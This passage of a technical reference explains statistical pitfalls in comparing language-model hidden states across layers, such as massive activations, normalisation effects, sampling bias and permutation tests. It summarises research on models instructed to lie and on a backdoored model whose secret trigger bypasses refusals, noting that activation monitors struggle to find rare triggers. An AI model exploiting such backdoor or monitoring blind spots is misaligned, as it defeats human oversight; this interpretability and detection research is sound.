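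In their self-harm study, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros plotted the average projection of the posts on the self-harm direction at each layer. The averages diverged mostly in the last two to four layers. Longer hidden-state vectors in those layers may explain part of this result, because the projections are in raw units and would show the same pattern if the vectors only grew longer.

### A shared direction and a few huge values

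Hidden states also tend to share a common direction, which researchers call anisotropy. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the hidden states of randomly chosen words had high cosine similarity in the language models of the time. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate these similarities. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are single values more than 3,000 times the average. They occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens and can be nearly the same whatever the input.

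More recent models show the same features. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and reported extremely long vectors at the first token in the middle layers. Measurements also depend on where in the model the vectors are taken from. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 in the final state of Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Averaging the same model's outputs over the tokens instead gave 0.45.

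Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component when all the tokens of ordinary text are included. In the middle layers of ten models, the share was 70% to 99.9%. For Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers counted from 0, they report the share at every layer:

| Hidden state | Variance along the first component |
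|---|---|
| Before any layer | 5% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layer 3 | 93% |
| Layer 7 | 91% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64% |
| Layer 11 after the final normalisation | 6% |

In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so the dominant component is a product of training.

Whether this affects a comparison of prompts depends on which tokens the researcher reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 3%, so a study that reads only the last token largely avoids the problem, provided the text starts with the special marker that Llama normally places there. Without the marker, the share was still 91% after removing the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so tokens further along must carry massive activations too. Such tokens may still be rare, since removing the 0.8% of tokens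 with the longest hidden states in an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base cut the share from 99.7% to 3%. A researcher can therefore check for the problem easily by listing the lengths of the hidden states and looking for a few that are far longer than the rest.

Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt can turn a massive activation into a measure of prompt length. Suppose the first token always has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens have 0. The average is 71.4 for a prompt of 14 tokens and 66.7 for a prompt of 15, so the averages differ by 4.8 only because the prompts have different lengths. A constant value is realistic. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the massive-activation token kept nearly the same magnitude and direction across the middle layers and across inputs.

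Large coordinates can also distort the measures that divide by spread. Suppose the squares have a third coordinate that varies within each group with a standard deviation of 100, for reasons unrelated to the labels, and the group averages differ by 10 in it by chance. The centroid distance rises from 5 to 11.2, and the difference-in-means direction points mostly along the new coordinate. Cohen's d falls from 5 to 0.125, although the first coordinate still separates the groups perfectly and a linear probe could find it.

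In the self-harm study, dominant coordinates could explain why Gemma-3-4B had a huge centroid distance and an accurate probe but a low Cohen's d. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not test this explanation, but recomputing d after standardising the coordinates would test it.

### The last layer and the final normalisation

Some software returns the last hidden state only after the final normalisation, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In Pythia-160M, this step cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%, so this step alone could completely change a PCA plot at the last layer.

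The normalisation also makes the lengths nearly constant. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found last-token lengths of around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Two hidden states of length 140 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 62.6 apart, and no two of that length can be more than 280 apart. If the other layers are not normalised, the last point on the distance curve depends almost entirely on the angles between hidden states, while all earlier points also depend on their lengths.

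The order of the steps also matters. The hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8) from the first section become identical when normalised, so their difference is then zero. Subtracting first gives (3, 4), which normalisation then turns into a vector of full length. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a related problem with difference-in-means vectors for emotions. Gemma's final normalisation has weights of up to about 82. When it was applied to the vectors themselves, their highest-ranked words matched the emotions less well, and "guilt" dropped out of the top five for the guilty vector. It is safer to normalise each hidden state before averaging.

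Using normalised copies at every layer would make the layers more comparable, but only if the learned weights were left out. Srivastava and Kanan found that these weights generally grow with depth in the 16 models they examined. In LLaMA-2 7B, the weights applied before the MLP also turn through an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last.

### What each correction costs

| Correction | What it fixes | What it costs |
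|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average of all prompts at the layer | High cosines caused by a shared offset | Cosines now depend on the mix of prompts, and distances don't change |
| Divide distances by the within-group spread | Growth in length | The ratio also rises when unrelated variation shrinks |
| Divide each coordinate by its within-group standard deviation | A few coordinates with very large variance | Coordinates that barely vary get as much weight as the rest, and correlations remain |
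| Whiten with a regularised covariance | Unequal spread in all directions, including correlated coordinates | The result depends on the strength of the regularisation |
| Remove dominant coordinates or the first component | Massive activations | The group difference may lie partly in what is removed |

Whitening rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all directions have equal variance. After whitening with the within-group covariance, the ordinary distance between centroids is the Mahalanobis distance. Small samples need regularisation. Delisle and Tan divide component i by √(λi + ε), where λi is its variance and ε is one ten-thousandth of the largest variance.

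In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component holds 99.9% of the variance and the other 3,583 share 0.1%, so this ε is several hundred times the average variance of those others. The whitening therefore mainly shrinks the few largest components and leaves the proportions among most of the rest nearly unchanged. ε also depends on the first component, whose variance changes enormously with depth, so the strength of the correction varies along a curve across layers. Tying ε to the median variance would make the correction more even.

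Removing the first component is simpler, but the model's predictions can depend on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed it at its average value while Qwen-2.5-7B was running, the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it stayed at 2.60 when they used the average value for each token position instead. The component therefore seems to carry little information beyond position in Llama, so an analyst can remove it from stored hidden states with less concern than in Qwen.

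The component to remove should be computed from neutral text, as in their study. In the two squares, the first principal component of the labelled prompts points along the line between the groups, so removing it would reduce the centroid distance to zero.

### The separating direction turns with depth

Even with perfect scaling, two layers may separate the groups along different directions. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros computed the difference-in-means direction for self-harm at every layer of four models, using 400 posts from one dataset and 600 from another. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. Between the first and last thirds of the network, it was 0.14 to 0.38, which corresponds to angles of roughly 68 to 82 degrees.

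A direction taken from an early layer is poorly suited to measuring the distance between groups at a late layer. If the centroids are 5 apart at the late layer and the early direction has a cosine of 0.27 with the line between them, projecting onto the early direction gives a gap of only 1.35.

Low cosines between distant layers can arise without any layer erasing or rewriting anything, so they do not by themselves show that the model represents self-harm afresh as depth increases, as Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude. Suppose every layer keeps the existing difference between the centroids and adds a new part at right angles to all earlier ones. The cosine between two distant layers is then the product of the cosines between the adjacent layers from one to the other. In Llama 3.2-3B, adjacent directions had an average cosine of 0.88 on the larger dataset, so layers 19 apart, the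 typical gap between the first and last thirds, would have a cosine of about 0.88¹⁹ = 0.09. The measured average was 0.27, so the direction turned less than in this simple case, where the early difference survives in full but becomes a small part of a larger one.

The directions from the two ends of the network have a cosine of 0.27, which is clearly more similar than chance, although the study calls them "nearly orthogonal". In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Real hidden states use fewer dimensions, so the spread expected by chance is somewhat larger. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers in a Llama model on unrelated tokens, and found an average cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

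The cosines between adjacent layers, 0.76 to 0.92, are high partly because each layer only adds to the hidden state. Most of any difference between two sets of posts therefore carries over to the next layer, even if the posts were assigned to the sets at random. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the similarity is specific to self-harm.

The result can also depend on how the directions are computed. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for six properties in Qwen3-235B. The weights of the trained probes were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.05. But the differences in means had a single dominant component in common, which the paper interprets as a signal that the prompt had been modified.

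### Honest answers, successful lies and failed lies

In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), Yang, Chan and colleagues avoid most of these problems by comparing two directions at the same layer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they took the direction from the centroid of the false statements to that of the true ones, then computed the cosine between the honest and lying directions in the full space.

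In the early layers, the two directions were nearly parallel. From around layer 9 they began to diverge, then passed through a right angle and became nearly opposite. The researchers measured this change as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The maximum possible drop is 2. It averaged 1.45 over 148 wordings of the instruction to lie, and was 1.40 for a task that required the model to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint.

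The results for the controls are less clear. The researchers expected hallucinated answers to show no rotation, but these scored 0.88, with p = 0.0003 in a permutation test. Answers in which the model agreed with a user's false opinion scored 1.16, but shuffling the truth labels produced a score at least as high about 63% of the time. A score based on the largest drop between any two layers tends to be high even for a noisy curve, so it means little unless it is compared with scores from shuffled labels.

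The reversal itself is partly a consequence of the task. The main analysis includes only successful lies, in which the model answers "True" to false statements and "False" to true ones. If late layers represent the coming answer, the difference between true and false statements there has to reverse. The direction for truth need not rotate at all. Suppose the difference has a truth part of length a, which is the same in both conditions, and at right angles to it an answer part of length b, which has opposite signs. The cosine between the honest and lying directions is then

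cos = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This is 1 when b = 0, zero when b = a, and −0.8 when b = 3a. An answer part that grows steadily with depth would look like a smooth rotation.

Yang and colleagues also followed individual runs through the layers and compared honest answers, successful lies and lies that failed because the model told the truth anyway. They projected each run onto three directions: true versus false, honest versus lying instruction, and successful versus failed lie. The paths started close together and began to separate at about layer 9.

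Failed lies moved with successful lies along the honest-versus-lying direction, so this direction seems to reflect the instruction. Along the success-versus-failure direction, they moved with the honest answers, which suggests that this direction reflects the outcome. The researchers defined the second direction by the difference between successful and failed lies, so those two groups were bound to differ along it, but nothing in that definition forced the honest answers to move with the failed lies.

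A classifier that used only these projections identified the type of run with 90% accuracy (chance is 33%). Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wording. It transferred less well to role-play in which the model had a motive to lie but was not told to. There, a classifier trained on the explicit lies scored 68%, compared with 82% for one trained on the role-play itself.

Failed lies also scored 1.03 for rotation, compared with 1.45 for successful ones, but the failures cover only six wordings of the instruction. In another test, the researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs. As they replaced more heads, the answers and the rotation shifted together towards those of the lying runs. The researchers take this as evidence that the two have a common cause, and don't claim that the rotation produces the lie.

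### What "the best layer" can mean

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that in Llama 3.2-3B, Cohen's d for the self-harm direction peaked at 2.20 at layer 14, while probe AUROC kept rising until layer 27 of 28. The two results are compatible because the probe isn't restricted to the line between the centroids.

The peak at layer 14 is also not very sharp, since d was still 2.08 at layer 27. With 300 posts per group, the standard error of a d this large is about 0.1, so the two layers are hard to tell apart by this measure. Reporting a range of layers that perform about equally well is more informative than reporting only the highest-scoring layer, whose score is somewhat inflated because it was the highest of many.

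The right measure depends on the purpose. For a detector built on a linear probe, the best layer is the one with the highest AUROC on held-out prompts, here layer 27. For finding where a distinction first appears, the relevant layer is the earliest one where separation on held-out prompts clearly exceeds the level for shuffled labels, which may come long before any peak. For steering, neither measure is enough, and the researcher has to try several layers and compare the effects on behaviour.

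Comparing models with different numbers of layers also requires deciding which layers correspond. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the middle of a model as relative depths from 0.35 to 0.70, or roughly layers 10 to 19 of 28.

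This fraction depends on whether a paper numbers the first layer 0 or 1. The self-harm study places the best probe layers at 93% to 97% of the network's depth, which matches its results if the first layer is number 0. But its table counts from 1, which makes the best layer the last one in six of eight cases and the second to last in the other two. In a model with 16 layers, a shift of one layer changes the relative depth by about 6 percentage points.

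Comparing layers by relative depth also assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in a deeper model. The first principal component didn't fit this assumption in the Pythia models that Delisle and Tan studied. It held 93% of the variance by layer 3 of the 12-layer model and 94% by layer 3 of the 24-layer model, which is the same absolute layer but relative depths of 0.25 and 0.125. Plotting the curves against both absolute and relative depth shows which scale lines them up better. A comparison can also use landmarks in the curves, such as the layer where held-out Cohen's d first reaches half its maximum.

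## Could the separation arise by chance?

With a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, two groups can look far apart even if the model doesn't distinguish them. The risk is greatest when a researcher uses the labels to find a direction and then measures the gap along it on the same prompts. The researcher can detect this error either by measuring the gap on new prompts or by repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels.

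### A flat boundary can fit any labels

In the LDA example, three dimensions were enough to separate every pairing of four prompts because a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points into two groups, however they are labelled. This holds when the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4,097 prompts. Above that, some labellings can't be separated, but a random labelling of 8,194 prompts still has an even chance of being separable.

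Perfect accuracy on the prompts used to fit a probe therefore doesn't show that the groups differ. Hidden states vary mainly in a few directions, but this reduces the problem only slightly, because a probe without regularisation can exploit tiny variations in the other directions.

### Why the centroids of random samples lie apart

The centroid distance has a similar problem, and its size is easy to calculate. Let μA and μB be the true centroids, which a researcher would get from unlimited prompts, and let mA and mB be the centroids of the actual samples. Each sample centroid is the true one plus a random error e, so

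mB − mA = (μB − μA) + (eB − eA)

The squared length of the right-hand side has three parts: the true squared distance, the squared length of eB − eA, and a cross term that averages zero. The mean of n independent prompts has 1/n of the variance of a single prompt in every coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives

expected D² = ‖μB − μA‖² + tr(ΣA)/nA + tr(ΣB)/nB

Suppose each group has 50 prompts, the 4,096 dimensions are independent with variance 1, and the true centroids coincide. The expected squared distance between the sample centroids, D², is then 4,096/50 + 4,096/50 = 163.8, so they lie about 12.8 apart. If we project the same prompts onto the line between the sample centroids, each group has a standard deviation of about 1 and Cohen's d is about 12.8. New prompts from the two groups, projected onto that line, would show no gap on average.

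An ordinary t-test on the projections would give t = 64, and would still give 64 with 500 prompts per group, because adding prompts shrinks the false gap and its calculated standard error at the same rate.

The next table adds a case with a true distance of 5, where the groups hardly overlap along the line that best separates them. All distances are in within-group standard deviations.

| Prompts per group | Same prompts, no true difference | Same prompts, true distance 5 | New prompts, true distance 5 |
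|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With 50 prompts per group, a real and very large difference between the groups raises the in-sample gap only from 12.8 to 13.7. The gap for new prompts underestimates the true difference because sampling error tilts the fitted direction away from the true one, but it is still a fair measure of how well the fitted direction works.

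Biologists met the same problem when they compared the shapes of bones. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) examined a method that projects specimens onto the axes through the group averages. With two groups, the only such axis is the difference-in-means direction. They divided 120 simulated specimens into three groups with no real differences, and the groups looked more and more distinct as they raised the number of measurements from 12 to 360.

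The effect was much weaker when the simulated measurements had the correlations found in real marmot jaws and monkey skulls. The coordinates of hidden states are also far from independent. If all the variance in the example lay in 50 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, the false gap would be √(50/50 + 50/50) = 1.4. That is far below 12.8 but still corresponds to an in-sample AUROC of 0.84.

For dimensions with unequal variances, the false value of Cohen's d is roughly

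√[k(1/nA + 1/nB)], where k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

k acts as an effective number of dimensions. It is 4,096 in the first setting and 50 in the second. An estimate of k from a few hundred prompts can't exceed the number of prompts, so it can be much too low. Shuffling the labels measures the false gap directly.

### Which measures resist the problem

The measures from the earlier sections differ greatly in how they respond. These are approximate values for 50 prompts per group and 4,096 independent dimensions:

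| Measure | No true difference | True distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| In-sample Cohen's d | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| AUROC of an unregularised probe on its own training prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher ratio F | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Energy distance | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Silhouette | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Cohen's d on new prompts | 0 | 1.8 |

The silhouette stays near zero without a true difference because it compares individual prompts and leaves out each prompt's distance to itself. In-sample Cohen's d, by contrast, is measured along a line chosen to separate the same prompts. But the silhouette is hardly higher at a true distance of 5, so it isn't good at detecting a true difference.

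When two groups don't truly differ, the energy distance is still positive, but only because its usual formula pairs each prompt with itself. Leaving out those pairs removes the bias. For groups of equal size, the part of the Fisher ratio that arises by chance is 1/n, regardless of the number of dimensions. Here that is 0.02, several times the 0.003 that a true distance of 5 adds.

### How many prompts PCA needs

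With few prompts, PCA can miss a real difference between the groups even if no other direction has more true variance. In the example with 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, each with variance 1, chance alone gives the first component of the sample a variance of about (1 + √40.96)² = 54.8, which can hide the group difference.

Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derived how closely the first component follows a true direction of extra variance. For two equal groups whose spread is the same in every direction, his result means that the component carries no information about the groups unless

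D > 2σ(d/n)^(1/4)

where D is the true centroid distance, σ the standard deviation in each direction and n the total number of prompts. In the example, the threshold is 2 × 40.96^(1/4) = 5.1. Statisticians call it the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains.

From Nadler's formulas we can also calculate Cohen's d along the first component:

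| True centroid distance | With 100 prompts | With 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

In this setting the value is the same for the plotted prompts and for new ones, so the plot doesn't exaggerate the gap the way a plot along the difference-in-means direction does. However, quadrupling the number of prompts lowers the threshold only from 5.1 to 3.6.

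The formulas are exact only for very large n and d. With finite samples, Nadler found no fixed threshold, but the component can still abruptly stop aligning with the true direction when the largest noise variance exceeds the variance due to the groups.

Other methods that ignore the labels face roughly the same limit. *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (2015) reports that no test can detect the two groups below it if the difference is spread over many coordinates. If only a few coordinates differ, specialised methods can do better. Using the labels helps much more. At a true distance of 5, PCA on 100 prompts does not find the separation, while the difference-in-means direction from the same prompts separates new ones with an AUROC of about 0.90.

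### Ten prompts with a trigger

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives an example with a real model. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, a backdoor planted by its makers. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts and had another model write a harmless prompt of similar form for each. For every prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the first token of the reply after each layer and joined these states into one long vector.

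They then fitted PCA to the 626 original prompts together with harmful prompts that contained the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10.

The small share of triggered prompts probably matters as much as their small number. If p is the triggered share and D is the distance between the group centroids, the between-group variance is p(1 − p)D². This is 0.22D² for 313 triggered prompts out of 939, but only 0.015D² for 10 out of 636, about 14 times less. If the model had 4,096 independent dimensions of equal variance, the D needed for PCA to detect the separation would rise from about 3 to about 13 standard deviations. Even with unlimited data, at the lower share the direction separating the groups could have less variance than topic and style, and so not appear in the plot.

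Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in hidden states. PCA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.695 with balanced groups to 0.038 when only 1% of the examples contained the concept. They conclude that methods based on hidden states are poorly suited to finding unknown backdoors. This is fair for monitoring, where nobody can label the triggered prompts in advance, but a researcher who already has both groups can use the labels and make the groups equal in size.

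### Correcting the distance

Using the bias formula, we can correct D² by subtracting tr(ΣA)/(nA − 1) and tr(ΣB)/(nB − 1), with the variances calculated by dividing by n, as elsewhere in this reference. For the two squares of four prompts each, the corrected value is 25 − 2/3 − 2/3 = 23.7, so the distance falls from 5 to 4.9.

With 50 prompts per group and 4,096 independent dimensions, the corrected squared distance averages 0 when there is no true difference and 25 when the true distance is 5. Its standard deviation when there is no true difference is about 3.6, so 25 is well outside the range expected by chance. Some corrected values will be negative, and replacing them with zero before averaging over layers or datasets would bring back part of the bias.

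The split-half version needs no formula for the spread:

1. Divide each group at random into two halves.
2. Compute the vector from centroid A to centroid B in each half separately.
3. Take the dot product of the two vectors.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and the dot product estimates the true squared distance. The cosine between the two vectors also shows how reliable the direction is. In the example with a true distance of 5, the cosine is only about 0.07, even though the difference is real.

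### Projecting prompts that the fit has not seen

For Cohen's d, AUROC or a plot, the equivalent safeguard is to fit the direction on some prompts and score others. To use all the prompts, a researcher can divide them into five parts, fit on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Standardising and choosing a regularisation strength or layer must use only the training parts if these steps use the labels or are tuned to the result.

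Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, used simulated data with three groups of 40 and no real differences between them. When they left out one specimen at a time, fitted the axes to the others and plotted the omitted specimen on those axes, the false clusters largely disappeared.

They also ran permutation tests on the distances between group averages, with a significance level of 5%. In the full space, the tests found a false difference about 5% of the time. In the ordinary projection, the rate was 25–30% with four variables and nearly 100% with 60 or more. With the left-out scores, it was still 15–25%. The left-out scores are therefore fair to plot, but a test that treats them as ordinary data finds false differences too often. The test should use the full space or repeat the whole cross-validation for every shuffle.

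### Permutation tests

A permutation test asks how large a measure would be if the labels had nothing to do with the hidden states. At one layer, it works as follows:

1. Compute the measure with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping the group sizes the same. For matched pairs, swap labels only within pairs.
3. Repeat the entire calculation, including any fitting of a direction or probe.
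4. Do this many times, for example 1,000.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 3 of 1,000 shuffled results reach the real one, p is 4/1,001, or 0.004.

A label-shuffling test can work even with a badly biased measure. With 50 prompts per group and a true distance of 5, the in-sample centroid distance is about 13.7. Shuffled labels give about 12.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the real value is well above what chance would produce. The test fails for accuracy on the training prompts, because real and shuffled labels both give 100%. A small p-value also doesn't show whether the groups differ in behaviour or in something else, such as length.

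Cardini and Polly's tests in the ordinary projection omitted step 3, so the axes stayed as the real labels had set them. Step 3 also matters for language models. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) developed a test for whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training, and checked it on simulated hidden states. A permutation test that refitted the probe for every shuffle gave false positives in 2.0–2.5% of cases. A bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe gave them in 3.0–8.7%, against an intended 5%.

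### When a paper reports the best layer

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and there were no true difference at any layer, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the actual probability is lower, by an amount that depends on the model and the prompts.

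In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), researchers trained probes for correctness in medical question answering, using four models and four writing styles, and then retrained them on shuffled labels. The retrained probes' AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best-layer values averaged 0.557 and reached 0.622. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores would explain the difference. A best-layer AUROC of 0.60 looks well above chance, but it falls within the range that shuffled labels produced. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the paper's main finding holds.

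The remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, using the same shuffled labels at every layer, and record the highest value of the measure across layers for each shuffle. Comparing the highest real value with these maxima gives a p-value that accounts for searching across layers. The value that only 5% of the maxima exceed can be drawn on the plot as a horizontal line, and any layer above it passes the corrected test. The measure needs a comparable scale across layers, because with raw centroid distances, the layers whose hidden states have the largest norms would produce nearly all the maxima.

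Braun describes this kind of maximum but ultimately tests a single combination of layers fixed in advance, so the test needs no correction. A third option is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and report its score on another.

### Bootstrap intervals

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how large the separation is and how precisely they have measured it, since a p-value shows neither. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own prompts, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat. They use the middle 95% of the results as an interval for the separation.

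The bootstrap interval is badly wrong for the raw centroid distance. In the example with no true difference, the sample centroids are 12.8 apart, and resampling adds the same kind of error again, so the bootstrap distances centre on about √(163.8 + 160.6) = 18. The interval excludes both the true distance of 0 and the observed 12.8. Subtracting the bias within each resample only brings the centre back to 12.8, because the bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population.

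A safer method is to fit the direction on one part of the prompts and bootstrap the scores of the other part. The resulting interval applies to that particular direction. Repeating the procedure with other splits shows how much the fitted direction varies. The prompts have to be split before resampling, or copies of one prompt can end up in both parts.

Any baseline that a researcher subtracts has its own uncertainty. Braun subtracted the separation that probes found between two sets of questions assumed absent from the training data. When he re-estimated this baseline with other random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. Including this variation raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

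### Templates and near-duplicates

These defences all assume the prompts are independent. Suppose a researcher writes five harmful and five harmless templates and fills in each in ten ways, so that each group has 50 prompts. If the versions of a template have almost the same hidden state, each group effectively has only five independent observations. With variance 1 in each of 50 dimensions, the false gap is then √(50/5 + 50/5) = 4.5, compared with 1.4 for 50 unrelated prompts per group.

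A random split doesn't reveal the error, because versions of every template fall on both sides and the held-out prompts also appear about 4.5 apart. The researcher has to keep all versions of a template on the same side. Matched pairs with opposite labels also have to stay together. If a harmful question is held out while its harmless counterpart stays in the training set, the probe tends to give the harmful question the counterpart's label, and accuracy can fall below chance.

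*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how language models represent diagnostic evidence, applies the same principle to permutation tests. Each prompt belongs to a scenario and carries one of four labels. In each of 1,000 shuffles, the researchers chose a random permutation of the four labels for each scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. In some tests, they also kept a whole family of scenarios out of the training data and tested on that family. Where they had tuned the regularisation strength, they repeated the tuning in every shuffle.

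If each template belongs entirely to one group, the permutation test has to shuffle whole templates between groups. Ten templates can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for a centroid distance is 1/126, or 0.008. Six templates can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so p can't fall below 0.1, however many versions of each template the researcher writes.

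## At which layers do behaviourally different groups separate?

When researchers compare activations at the last token of the prompt, they usually find little separation between groups in the first quarter of the layers, a steep rise from there to about halfway through the model, and little change afterwards. True and false statements show this pattern most clearly. Separation can vary across layers in a very different way at other token positions, and the layer where it peaks often depends as much on the measure as on the model.

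### True and false statements

Much of this work goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how Llama models represent simple statements of the form "The city of X is in Y." In PCA plots of the hidden states, true and false statements separated into two groups in the early to middle layers. Sentences that joined two claims with "and" separated in later layers.

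Long and colleagues tested the same kind of statement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Besides the honest and deceptive instructions quoted in the first section, they used a neutral one that doesn't mention honesty. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model's verdict. For 1,496 city statements, PCA plots of Llama's hidden states show the true and false groups starting to separate at layer 8. By layer 14 a straight line almost divides them, and they remain distinct up to layer 32. The plots look similar under all three instructions.

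On two datasets of more varied statements, the true and false groups instead overlapped in the PCA plots at every layer. CommonClaim contains 4,450 claims written by an older language model, such as "Crazy ants have taken over Cape Canaveral", and CounterFact contains 31,960 statements about people, places and things. Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to the variety of words and sentence structures, which accounts for the directions with the most variance, as topic and style did in the threshold example.

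The labels are also less reliable here, because Llama correctly classified only 77% of the CommonClaim statements under the honest instruction, compared with 97% of the simple affirmative ones. But wrong labels can't fully explain the overlap. If the hidden states formed two clusters based on the model's answers, PCA would still show two clusters, with about 23% of the points in the wrong colour. The plots show a single cloud, so any direction for truth must rank below the first two components.

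The linear probes give a more precise picture of the layers. Long and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression and a method called TTPD, which looks for a truth direction that also works for negated statements. These are the accuracies of the TTPD probes, in percent:

| Layer | Llama, honest | Llama, deceptive | Gemma, honest | Gemma, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
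| 12 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.5 |
| 24 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 81.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 74.6 |

At layer 8 of Llama, where the city plot begins to show two groups, the probes perform barely above chance. These results are compatible because the probes were tested on topics or sentence forms absent from their training data, whereas the plot covers a single topic. A difference that exists only for cities, such as how often a city and a country appear together in ordinary text, could separate the points in the plot without helping a probe classify statements about chemical elements.

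Most of these accuracy curves are better described as plateaus, although Long and colleagues report peaks at layers 14 to 16 in Llama and at layer 21 in Gemma. Llama's accuracy under the honest instruction stays between 81% and 84% from layer 16 to layer 32. The logistic regression probes vary more, but their standard deviations are mostly between 3 and 8 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

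The table also weakens one of the paper's negative results. The PCA plots of CommonClaim and CounterFact for Gemma show layer 16, where the probes reach only 56% to 62% even though they use the full hidden state. A plot at that layer would probably show little separation even if the method worked well, and layer 21 or 24 would have been a fairer choice.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

Comparing true with false statements under each instruction doesn't reveal how the instruction changes the hidden states. Under the deceptive instruction, the model should always give the opposite of the true verdict, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well with the signs of its weights flipped. Long and colleagues conclude from the similar accuracies under all three instructions that the model preserves the facts and that the lie comes from a later change in which word it selects.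 But they trained separate probes for each instruction, and the accuracies could be just as high if the middle layers already contained the false verdict.

A better test is to train a probe under one instruction and apply it under the other. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, did this with LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had labelled correctly with a probability above 85%, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. They also started the model's answer with words such as "The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be "True" or "False". With the most effective prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie.

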